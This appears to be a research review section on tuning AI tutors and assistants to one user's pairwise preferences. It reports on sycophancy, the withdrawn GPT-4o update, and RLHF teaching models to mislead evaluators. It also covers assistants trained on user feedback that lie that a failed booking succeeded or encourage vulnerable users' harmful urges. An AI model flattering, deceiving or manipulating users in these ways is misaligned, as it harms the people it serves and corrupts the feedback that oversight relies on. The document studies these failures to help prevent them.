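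Some developers added a criterion when they saw a new kind of mistake, and others loosened existing criteria. Two first rejected any output containing a word that wasn't a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most words were proper nouns. Several wanted to change earlier grades. One developer twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades, which would have hidden the change in criteria from any system learning from the grades.

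Changes in a user's criteria affect pairwise choices less than grades. If the student lowers her standards to what the tutors can manage, her preference between two answers may stay the same. A new criterion also leaves an earlier choice valid if the two candidates didn't differ in that respect. When she discovers in the second round that she likes an opening question, her choice of B over A still stands, because neither tutor asked one. But if an earlier pair did differ in a quality she hadn't yet noticed, the system will have taken her choice as evidence that she doesn't care about it.

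*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar shifts among experts and lay users, but questioned whether the shifts were genuine. Some criteria faded once participants started reading outputs, possibly because the outputs drew their attention elsewhere. In a tuning loop, the criteria the student discovers will also depend on how the candidates happen to differ. *RubricCraft* (2026) uses this link deliberately, deriving criteria from the points where several attempts at a task diverge, without asking a user for grades. A tuning system could do the same and then ask the student which differences matter to her.

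### Tastes that vary with the task and the week

Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, compared psychological profiles of 1,667 Reddit users in different contexts. They attributed 74% of the variation to differences within the same person and 26% to differences between people. As *Personas Are Not People* (2026) notes, that calculation didn't remove measurement noise, so context accounts for less than 74%. The profiles also describe people's traits, not the answers they like. Kirk and colleagues found that in conversations with AI models, people's behaviour varied with the subject on every dimension measured but hardly at all with the model. For example, people revealed more about themselves when discussing their values than in unguided conversations.

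A preference can be stable and still not apply to the question at hand. People seem to recognise easily whether one applies. Two annotators for *PairPref* (2026) agreed 99% of the time when judging whether a stated preference applied in each of 400 situations. Assistants do this less well. In the full study of 87 ChatGPT users, participants preferred an answer that drew on their stored personal information 39% of the time and one that ignored it 42% of the time. When the model had instructions to use the information wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. A tutor that applies a student's taste for brevity to every question could disappoint her in the same way.

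Over longer periods, preferences themselves change. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they were planning, rated six preferences it might affect and rated them again two weeks later. After 17.5% of the 470 events that went ahead, two to five of the six ratings had changed by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of that change must be ordinary inconsistency. The researchers excluded postponed and cancelled events from this estimate, although those could have shown how much ratings change when nothing happens. Most of the preferences concerned daily life, such as food and work habits, so the survey gives little evidence of how fast a taste in tutors changes.

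### When the assistant changes the taste

The tutor may also change the student's taste. After a month of three-sentence explanations, she may lose patience with longer ones, and her choices will then appear to confirm the system's earlier estimate of her taste.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this situation with a reward function that depends on the user's current taste, which the assistant's actions can change. Suppose the student now gives long answers a utility of 2 and short ones a utility of 1, but after a month of short answers she would give long ones 1 and short ones 3. Which length the system should choose then depends on whether it is judged by her present or her later taste, and a system that aims for the highest eventual score would do better by changing her taste. Carroll and colleagues compare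 eight ways of defining the right objective and conclude that each either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

Some evidence suggests that contact with an assistant changes what people want. Two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found that people who had shared their feelings with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human the next time. The researchers caution that participants chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief.

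In *Tailored to you* (2026), people in every experimental group found a chatbot more competent and useful, and felt closer to it, as the sessions went on. Satisfaction can rise just as much without tuning, so a rise is weak evidence that tuning works. A fairer test would compare the tuned tutor with the original after the student has used both for the same amount of time.

### What a tuning system can do about it

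The kidney study modestly supports UserAlign's reliance on short sessions. The further apart one person's sessions were, the less the models fitted to them agreed, although the correlation was only −0.12. Short sessions help less with criteria drift, because Shankar and colleagues observed it within single sessions. A single short session also can't show whether a taste is temporary.

Repeating pairs measures consistency directly, but a few repeats reveal little. With three repeated pairs, a user with the 68% match rate would give the same answer on all three 31% of the time, and someone choosing at random would do so 12.5% of the time. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) repeats 20 scenarios per participant and gives more weight to consistent participants. That works for pooling many people's answers, but 20 repeats would double the length of a student's session. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend such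 checks but leave open whether filtering or reweighting answers produces a better reward model.

Checking whether all of a user's choices fit one ranking avoids the repeats, but it can overstate how consistent the user is. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), 83% to 89% of each evaluator's choices fitted the ranking implied by those choices. But each evaluator compared only 170 pairs drawn from 130 texts, so a text appeared fewer than three times on average, and a ranking based on so little data tends to fit the choices it came from.

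To follow a changing taste, the system can give old choices less weight by multiplying each choice's term in the logistic loss by γ^k, where k is the number of rounds since the choice. With γ = 0.9, a choice from ten rounds ago has a weight of 0.35, and the whole history never counts for more than ten fresh choices. This helps if the student has changed her mind, but it discounts useful data if she is merely inconsistent. Keswani and colleagues cite a method that favours recent choices, but they didn't test it on their participants. They argue that choices alone can't show why someone changed, so systems should also ask for reasons. Wu's results are a reason to be cautious about trusting the replies.

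Asking users whether their preferences have changed may be more reliable than inferring it from their history. Li, Paranjape and colleagues gave 25 language models long histories of simulated users, some of whose preferences had changed after a life event. Every model chose the outdated preference more often than it would have if its errors had been spread evenly across the wrong answers. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points. A tutor could ask at the start of each term whether the student still wants brief answers.

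A more optimistic reply is that the procedure is partly meant to help users discover their criteria. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of the developers told Shankar and colleagues. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a scoring tool built on the idea that criteria should come from looking at outputs. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a language model to help users reflect on their values, and cites consumer research in which thinking about trade-offs made people's stated preferences more stable. In the kidney study, some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they had settled on what mattered or because they were tired.

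Helping someone form criteria can also turn into supplying them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* trained people to choose the way its algorithm assumed they would, which made their choices easier to learn from. A researcher could test whether tuning had helped the student discover her own taste by waiting a few weeks, then asking her to choose between her tutor and one tuned for somebody else, without telling her which is which. None of these studies ran that test.

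## When the preferred answer is not the better one

When a user chooses between two answers, she can see how long each one is, how confident it sounds and whether it praises her, but she often can't tell whether it is correct or will still help her next week. Anything that makes an answer more appealing without making it better will therefore win comparisons, and the system will offer more of it. This can happen even if her criteria are stable and the system infers them perfectly.

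Suppose the student compares Tutor E, which is plain and never makes mistakes, with Tutor F, which opens every reply with a compliment and makes a mistake in a fifth of its explanations. She notices half of these mistakes and picks E whenever she does, which decides 10% of rounds. In the other 90%, the two explanations look equally good to her, and the compliment leads her to pick F two times in three. F therefore wins 0.9 × 2/3, or 60%, of rounds.

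More rounds make this worse, because a tutor that wins 60% of them becomes more likely to come out ahead, whether it wins by being better or by flattery. Even if the user noticed every mistake, F would still win two-thirds of the 80% of rounds in which it made none, or 53% of all rounds. On these assumptions, F loses its lead only if she notices mistakes in more than a quarter of its answers.

### Agreement and flattery

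The best-studied case is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues found it in all five assistants they tested for *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

Those assistants are now obsolete, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for a cause in people's choices. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features. From these comparisons, they used logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred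 by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to this question with a stricter definition. Agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic, so they had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid as well as how strongly each answer agreed with it. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

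| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | Crdworkers imagining they had asked the question | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to the site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the remaining gap came from cases where the user was right, which weakens the case that people generally reward flattery. But Chatbot Arena, the dataset closest to tuning an assistant to one user because its visitors judge answers to their own questions, shows the strongest preference for agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test whether people are more lenient towards answers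 that flatter them personally.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants in the United States, on how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read one piece of advice. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. The advice either endorsed the participant's behaviour or disapproved of it.

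In the chatbot experiment, people who received the endorsing advice rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others, and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the advice 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return for more advice. The effects on people's judgments were larger in the imagined disputes. Neither a neutral, machine-like tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI reduced them. Some participants described the flattering chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

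Each participant saw only one kind of advice. In a pairwise choice, the user would see the frank answer next to the flattering one, which might make the flattery easier to recognise but might also make the frank answer look unkind. These experiments can't show which effect is stronger.

One possible remedy is for the user to state her criteria before choosing. Sharma and colleagues tested a version of this with a reward model instead of a person. They began each conversation with a request for truthful answers, then had the reward model pick the best of up to 32 answers. The answers it picked were consistently less sycophantic than those it picked without the request.

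Badly worded criteria can have the opposite effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as supportiveness, as likely to reward flattery, and had a language model write grading criteria for them. The criteria for supportiveness favoured answers that "validate their views". They then trained a small model on the grades from each set of criteria. On average, these models agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. The difference is small, but it appeared for all 20 values. The student would probably do better to write "tell me when I'm wrong" than "be supportive".

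### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after fully releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, which 9to5Mac quoted, the company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

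The update had passed its tests. OpenAI tries new versions on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their side-by-side preferences and how much they use the model. These users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It later said this was the wrong decision.

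A tuning system can repeat this mistake on a small scale. If its designer checks the student's final tutor by asking whether she prefers it to the original, the check will miss the same problems as the choices that produced the tutor. OpenAI's remedies were to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user metrics look good. OpenAI could also return everyone to the previous version within about a day. A tuning system should keep the student's earlier tutors so that she can go back to one too.

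### How training amplifies a small bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on people's choices makes a model more sycophantic. In their idealised version of the process, training changes how often the model gives each answer:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β · r)

Here r is the reward model's score for the answer, and β sets how strongly training favours high scores.

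Suppose the student states a false belief, and the model initially agrees with her in 20% of its answers. In 60% of comparisons, she chooses an answer that agrees with her over one that corrects her, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. Training on this same mild preference raises the share of agreeing answers to 27% with β = 1 and to 66% with β = 5.

Agreement with false beliefs becomes more common exactly when the average of e^(β · r) is higher among the agreeing answers than among the corrections. With a large β, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can be enough. But if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs before training, there is almost nothing for training to amplify. Similarly, choosing among personas can't produce a flattering winner if none of the personas flatter.

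Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a right one, and scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the questions. Generating more responses and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

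They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would bring the share of agreeing answers back to 20%. They prove that a penalty of the right size changes the trained model's behaviour less than any other way of preventing an increase in sycophancy. They didn't test the penalty themselves, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy.

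The penalty requires a program that can recognise both agreement and false beliefs. If the program misses subtle forms of agreement, training can favour those forms. The penalty also can't apply to a user's preferences, because they are neither true nor false. If the student says she learns best from examples, the tutor should usually go along with it.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 17 models in which training on preferences amplified sycophancy, while larger models and models trained in reasoning resisted it better. Among the 14 models Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested, rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% before the models had any information about the user. The choice of underlying model may therefore matter more than anything the tuning system does.

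### Length and formatting

A long answer with headings and bullet points can look more thorough than it is. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that people tend to approve flawed answers that are verbose or assertive. It also cites the case of a model that learned from votes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, to write longer answers of lower quality.

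Length matters on public comparison sites because a developer could move up the ranking by making a model's answers longer. Chatbot Arena's style-controlled ranking deals with this by adding length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length alone, the formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B + c · (l_A − l_B)))

Here l_A and l_B are the lengths of the two answers, and c measures how much voters favour longer ones. The system estimates c together with the utilities, then ranks the models by the utilities alone.

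Suppose Tutor A wins 65% of its comparisons with Tutor B, a gap of 0.62 in log-odds, and A's answers are 200 words longer on average. If the length coefficient c is 0.2 per 100 words, length accounts for most of the gap (0.4). The remaining 0.22 means that A would win about 55% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

To estimate c, the system needs comparisons in which the difference in length varies. Otherwise, it cannot separate the effect of length from the user's other reasons for preferring an answer. A few dozen choices by one user will give only a rough estimate, whereas a public site can use a very large number of votes.

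Correcting for length also has a different purpose when tuning for one person. In a public ranking, length distracts from the quality of the models, but the student wants to set the length of her tutor's answers, and a ranking based on utilities alone would leave out her dislike of long explanations. A tuning system should therefore keep both estimates, using c to decide how long the answers should be and the utilities to choose between tutors. A simpler solution is to give both candidates the same word limit in any round meant to test something other than length.

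Neither solution shows whether the length she likes is good for her. If she picks short explanations because they are quicker to read, she may be skipping the step she will need in the exam. The correction separates her preference for length from her other preferences, but it can't show whether following any of them benefits her.

### Persuasion without accuracy

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on approval teaches a model to persuade people instead of being right. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes and access to the story. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to check it. The researchers compared each model before and after training, using 250 questions per task.

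Training with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes raised evaluators' approval of answers to questions about stories by 9.4 percentage points, but accuracy barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 47% of its wrong answers before training and 70% afterwards. In the programming task, approval rose by 14.3 points, also with almost no improvement in accuracy. The trained models invented or cherry-picked evidence from the stories and wrote programs that passed evaluators' simple tests but failed harder ones.

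These results are now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the code had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the stories at all. The model being trained therefore had little chance to become more accurate, and the reward model could only score arguments on how convincing they sounded.

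When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened stories, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. They reran only one of the three experimental settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. The original study is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training with adequate information, though it may still show what happens when nobody can check the answers.

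If the student is new to statistics, she can judge two explanations by little except how convincing they sound. Her tutor usually has the knowledge it needs, unlike the model that was given shortened stories, so the more convincing explanation will often be the more accurate one. The more convincing explanation is most likely to be the less accurate one on topics where the tutor is unreliable.

A separate accuracy check would help because it doesn't depend on the student's judgment. The system could give each candidate a set of questions with known answers and drop any that makes a mistake before she sees it. Tutor F, which is wrong a fifth of the time, would get through 10 such questions without a mistake 11% of the time, and through 20 only 1% of the time. The student would then choose only between tutors that had passed.

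Sharma and colleagues tested how much a perfect check could reduce sycophancy. They instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions and generated 4,096 answers to each one. For the hardest misconceptions, Anthropic's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. A selector that always preferred true answers reduced this to about 25%. In those remaining cases, it seems that none of the 4,096 answers corrected the user, so even a perfect check can't replace a better generator.

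### Learning to manipulate susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give a bad rating if the assistant mentioned it. After training, the assistant falsely told the user that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

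In another setting, users described a harmful urge, such as taking drugs, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. Some users, called "gameable", rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, while others rewarded sound advice. The chatbot learned to tell the two groups apart from details in their background. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, it learned to encourage their urges while continuing to respond appropriately to the others. An average over all users would hide this behaviour almost completely.

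The manipulative models often scored no worse on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led the trained model to manipulate users more subtly.

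Williams and colleagues simulated the users and wrote the gameable ones to be gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, so the study can't show how common such users are. The general concern has held up better than the findings on persuasion. Chandna and colleagues, who include one of the researchers from this study, say that training on user feedback has since led deployed systems to mislead people.

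A system tuned to one person doesn't have to find the susceptible user among many. If the student rewards a tutor for telling her that she needn't revise, every round moves the system towards tutors that say so. The pressure is weaker, though, because she makes a few dozen choices, while Williams and colleagues used thousands of conversations. A system that can only choose among prewritten personas also can't develop a new way to manipulate her. The risk is greater when the system rewrites prompts or trains weights over months of use.

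### Whether tuning to one person makes this worse

A preference for agreement can remain however many people's choices are pooled, because pooling averages out only the biases that people don't share. Shapira and colleagues point out that people on opposite sides of an issue can both reward agreement with their own views, and a reward model trained on their choices then learns to favour whatever the user already believes.

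Tuning an assistant to one person could strengthen its bias toward agreeing with that person. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is greatest when the person who asks the question also judges the answers. For example, if a student wrongly thinks that a larger sample always has a larger standard deviation, an answer that repeats this will look correct to her. A separate judge might not share her mistake.

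There is better evidence that information about a user makes assistants more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each designed to invite sycophantic agreement from a particular invented user. Adding a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message changed the rate of inappropriate agreement as follows:

| Information added before the message | Change in percentage points |
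| --- | --- |
| Profile of the user | +7.0 |
| Profile of the user, then a long conversation about science and maths | +2.4 |
| Long conversation with the user or another invented person, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 |
| Long conversation about science and maths, no profile | −1.5 |

A different user's profile made little difference, so the effect depends on the information about this user. All 14 models became more sycophantic with the user's own profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users and their messages were artificial and designed to provoke sycophancy, so these figures don't show how often it occurs in normal use.

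*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also found that models agreed with the user more when they had a stored profile of that user, though not in every model. The paper suggests that models often personalise their answers by mirroring the user's views. Unlike a general assistant, one with a memory of past conversations can also confirm a user's false claim to have told it something before. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this.

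None of these studies tuned an assistant by pairwise choices, but a persona that such a system writes for the student would contain similar information about her and might also tell the tutor to be encouraging. A researcher could easily test the tuned tutor with the method of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, by giving it and the original tutor the same false statements and counting how many each corrects. The statements should come from the student's subject, since a tutor may correct false claims about history and still accept her mistaken calculation.

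If the student is right whenever she states an opinion in the tuning rounds, her choices don't show whether she likes agreement or accuracy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern about large preference datasets. Including some questions with a deliberate mistake would separate the two preferences, provided she learns of the mistake before she chooses.

A single user also has an advantage over a crowd because she can ask to be challenged. When the 14 models were tested without profiles, the average rate of inappropriate agreement was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement and 14% when the user seemed open to it. After a long conversation with the user, the rate was still higher when the user seemed closed. The user's attitude was signaled by the wording of the messages, so the result only suggests that a standing request for criticism would help.

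The student's request to have her mistakes pointed out would have to stay outside the tuning loop. If it is part of the persona being tuned, a tutor without it may win a few rounds by being more pleasant, and the system will drop the request. The designer could put it in a part of the system prompt that the student can edit but her choices can't change. She would then have to decide openly that she no longer wants criticism, rather than lose it by picking the kinder of two answers on a bad evening.

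### Liking now and benefiting later

A choice made after one answer or one conversation can't take account of what happens later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* compared immediate preferences with later effects in a randomised trial of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers used a steering vector to make the chatbot behave more or less like a friend. The friendlier versions told jokes, for example, and claimed to have feelings and experiences.

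In the first session, participants rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as people came to find the friendly versions less engaging and the reserved ones more engaging. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

After four weeks, the friendly versions had not measurably improved emotional health, loneliness or social connection. But people who had used them felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. The researchers classified 23% of all participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimated that one additional person developed this pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a reserved one.

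A tuning session on the first day would have captured the friendly chatbots at their most appealing. It would still have favored the versions that participants found slightly more engaging at the end. But it would have overstated the difference, and it wouldn't have shown that the friendlier manner brought no lasting benefit. Users also wouldn't have chosen the friendliest version, because the most appealing one was only moderately friendly. The trial didn't include pairwise choices, and results for companionship may not apply to tutoring.

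One remedy is to ask the user to judge after she knows the outcome, for example once the student's exercises have been marked. This would reveal mistakes she had missed. But as the example of Tutor F showed, she might still prefer the flattering tutor even if she knew about every mistake, because the compliments would still influence her choice in all the other rounds.

Measuring the outcome directly would avoid that problem but require much more data. Suppose the student answers 80% of quiz questions correctly after lessons with Tutor E and 70% after lessons with Tutor F. She would need to answer about 60 questions on each tutor's lessons to have a 90% chance of scoring higher with E. That is too many for choosing among 20 candidates, but it may be practical for comparing her final tutor with her first.

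## Fitting a few choices too closely

Even when a user's choices reflect what is good for her, the system can infer the wrong preferences from them. Ten or twenty choices are evidence about the candidates she compared and others like them. For other candidates, the fitted model of her taste has to extrapolate, so its predictions will be too high for some and too low for others. If the system then searches hundreds of candidates for the highest predicted utility, it will tend to pick one whose prediction is too high. Over-optimisation is continuing this search so far that predicted utility keeps rising while the user's real satisfaction falls.

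Suppose the student has compared explanations of 80 to 300 words and picked the shorter one every time. A linear model gives brevity a positive weight, so it scores a five-word explanation higher than any she compared, though it would be useless to her. The model still correctly predicts every choice she made, and its error does no harm until the generator produces an explanation that short.

### When the score rises and satisfaction falls

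Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect. Human judgments would have cost too much, so a large reward model played the user, and its score counted as the true one. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, had a language model write n answers to each request, and kept the answer that the small model scored highest. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and then fell. This formula fitted the true score:

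R = d(α − βd), where d² = log n − (n − 1)/n

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from those the language model gives by default. The number α sets how fast the true score rises at first, and β sets how quickly the small model's errors offset that rise. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is 0.63, reached when the system picks from 12 answers. The score falls to 0.46 with 100 answers and returns to its starting value with about 1,400.

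The small models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, far more than one user will make. Methods that fit a few weights to ready-made features need much less data but still make errors. Frontier language models also make errors when predicting a user's taste. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the most accurate model, Gemini-3-Flash, predicted individual users' preferences with accuracy below 76% in every domain.

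Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a system should search given the number of comparisons it has. They assume that the true scores of different answers are independent and follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. The average improvement over the default is then at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of all answers that suit a given request, and K is a limit on d². The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The choices give no information about the rest, so picking one of those gives only an average result. The system can therefore do no better than the best of the compared answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as their number grows.

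With p = 1, the ceiling is 2.5σ for ten comparisons and 3.9σ for 1,000. Making a hundred times as many choices raises the ceiling by less than 60%, which is encouraging for anyone who will make only ten. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the highest true score that selection reached closely followed the predicted curve.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting K near log(pM). When the system picks the best of n answers, this means n should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The rule is only a rough guide for personas, because similar personas have similar utilities and a choice between two of them is also evidence about others.

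*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) attributes the fall in the true score to errors on rare answers with extreme scores, which a larger search is more likely to find. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the true score can also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, so a designer can't assume that a little selection is always safe.

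Overfitting is probably a modest risk for one user with a small pool of answers. UserAlign still beat the default when it searched 1,000 food answers after only five choices, and the user could reject the champion in any round. The risk is greater when a system acts on predicted utility without such a check, as T-POP does with every word.

### Learning the wrong reason

Suppose the student asks three factual questions. Each time, she gets a short, correct answer and a long, wrong one. She picks the correct one and doesn't care about length. As in the earlier linear model, each quality is 1 or −1, and the penalty has λ = 1.

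If the system measures only brevity, it gives brevity a weight of 0.88. It then predicts that she would choose a short wrong answer over a long correct one 85% of the time, though she would actually reject the wrong answer. If the system also measures correctness, it gives each quality a weight of 0.57 and predicts that she would choose each answer half the time.

One more pair largely solves the problem if the system measures both brevity and correctness. If it shows her a short wrong answer next to a long correct one and she picks the correct one, the weight on brevity falls to 0.20 and the weight on correctness rises to 0.94.

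Coincidences like this are common when there are few choices. A quality unrelated to her taste has a one in four chance of lining up with all three choices, in one direction or the other. Among ten such qualities, the chance that at least one lines up is 94%. After ten choices, that chance falls to 2%. But a linear model combines qualities, and one with 64 features, like UserAlign's, can normally fit any record of ten choices, including random clicks. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the system has learned her taste.

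Reward models trained on far more data also learn to prefer answers for the wrong reasons, which *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) calls shortcuts. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of an answer had an average correlation of 0.36 with reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Its remedy is to add training pairs in which the answer with the superficial feature loses, similar to the fourth pair above.

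*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for one shortcut can make a model rely on another. It cites two corrections for length that more than doubled the failure rate on requests where people wanted the longer answer. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), direct preference optimisation over-optimises too, and smaller models extrapolate more strongly on simple features such as length. Cai and colleagues expect these problems to be worse for personal reward models because such models learn from so little feedback, but they present this as a warning, not a measured result.

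### The winner's disappointment

Picking the option with the best record misleads even if the system has learned no wrong reasons for the user's choices. Suppose it compares each of 20 tutors with the default tutor five times, and all 20 are exactly as good as the default. Some will do well by luck, and the best record will average 89% wins, although every tutor's true win rate is 50%.

If the tutors really differ, the winner is usually better than average, but by less than its record suggests. Let s be the standard deviation of the tutors' true utilities and e that of the errors in the system's estimates. If both follow normal curves, then on average

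true lead = apparent lead × s² / (s² + e²)

where the lead is the distance above the average tutor. With s = e = 1, the top-scoring tutor of 20 appears to lead by 2.64 and really leads by 1.32. The tutor that is truly best leads by 1.87. Statisticians call this shortfall the winner's curse.

By the same formula, random error alone can't produce the curve that Gao and colleagues found. A higher estimate always means a higher true utility on average, so with more selection the true utility falls short of the estimate but never declines. As they point out, a decline requires another kind of error, such as the high score for a five-word explanation.

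*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the shortfall in a process much like champion and challenger. A language model rewrote its own instructions, and the system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on new ones. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. The first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

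Those questions had right answers, so the system could grade each reply without error. But a user sometimes picks the answer she likes less, which makes e larger. If the student's final tutor won on only 16 comparisons, its win was probably due even more to luck.

### Behaviour that no comparison tested

Suppose a user tunes a general assistant by comparing recipes, and the winning persona is brief, confident and free of warnings. The next day she asks whether she can take two medicines together. Her recipe choices give no evidence about how the assistant should answer this question, but it uses the same persona for every question.

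The best-known evidence that tuning one trait changes others comes from *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026; first released in 2025). The researchers rewrote the answers in 1,617 real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same, and trained five models on them. Error rates on questions about facts, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine then rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. But four of the five models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

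To check whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, which suggests that training alone doesn't explain the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reached a different conclusion with a different control. They trained models on conversations from the same public collection without changing the tone. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

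| Test | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| Common misconceptions | 74% | 65% | 65% |
| Honesty under pressure | 50% | 34% | 42% |
| Trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Medical exam questions | 59% | 57% | 56% |

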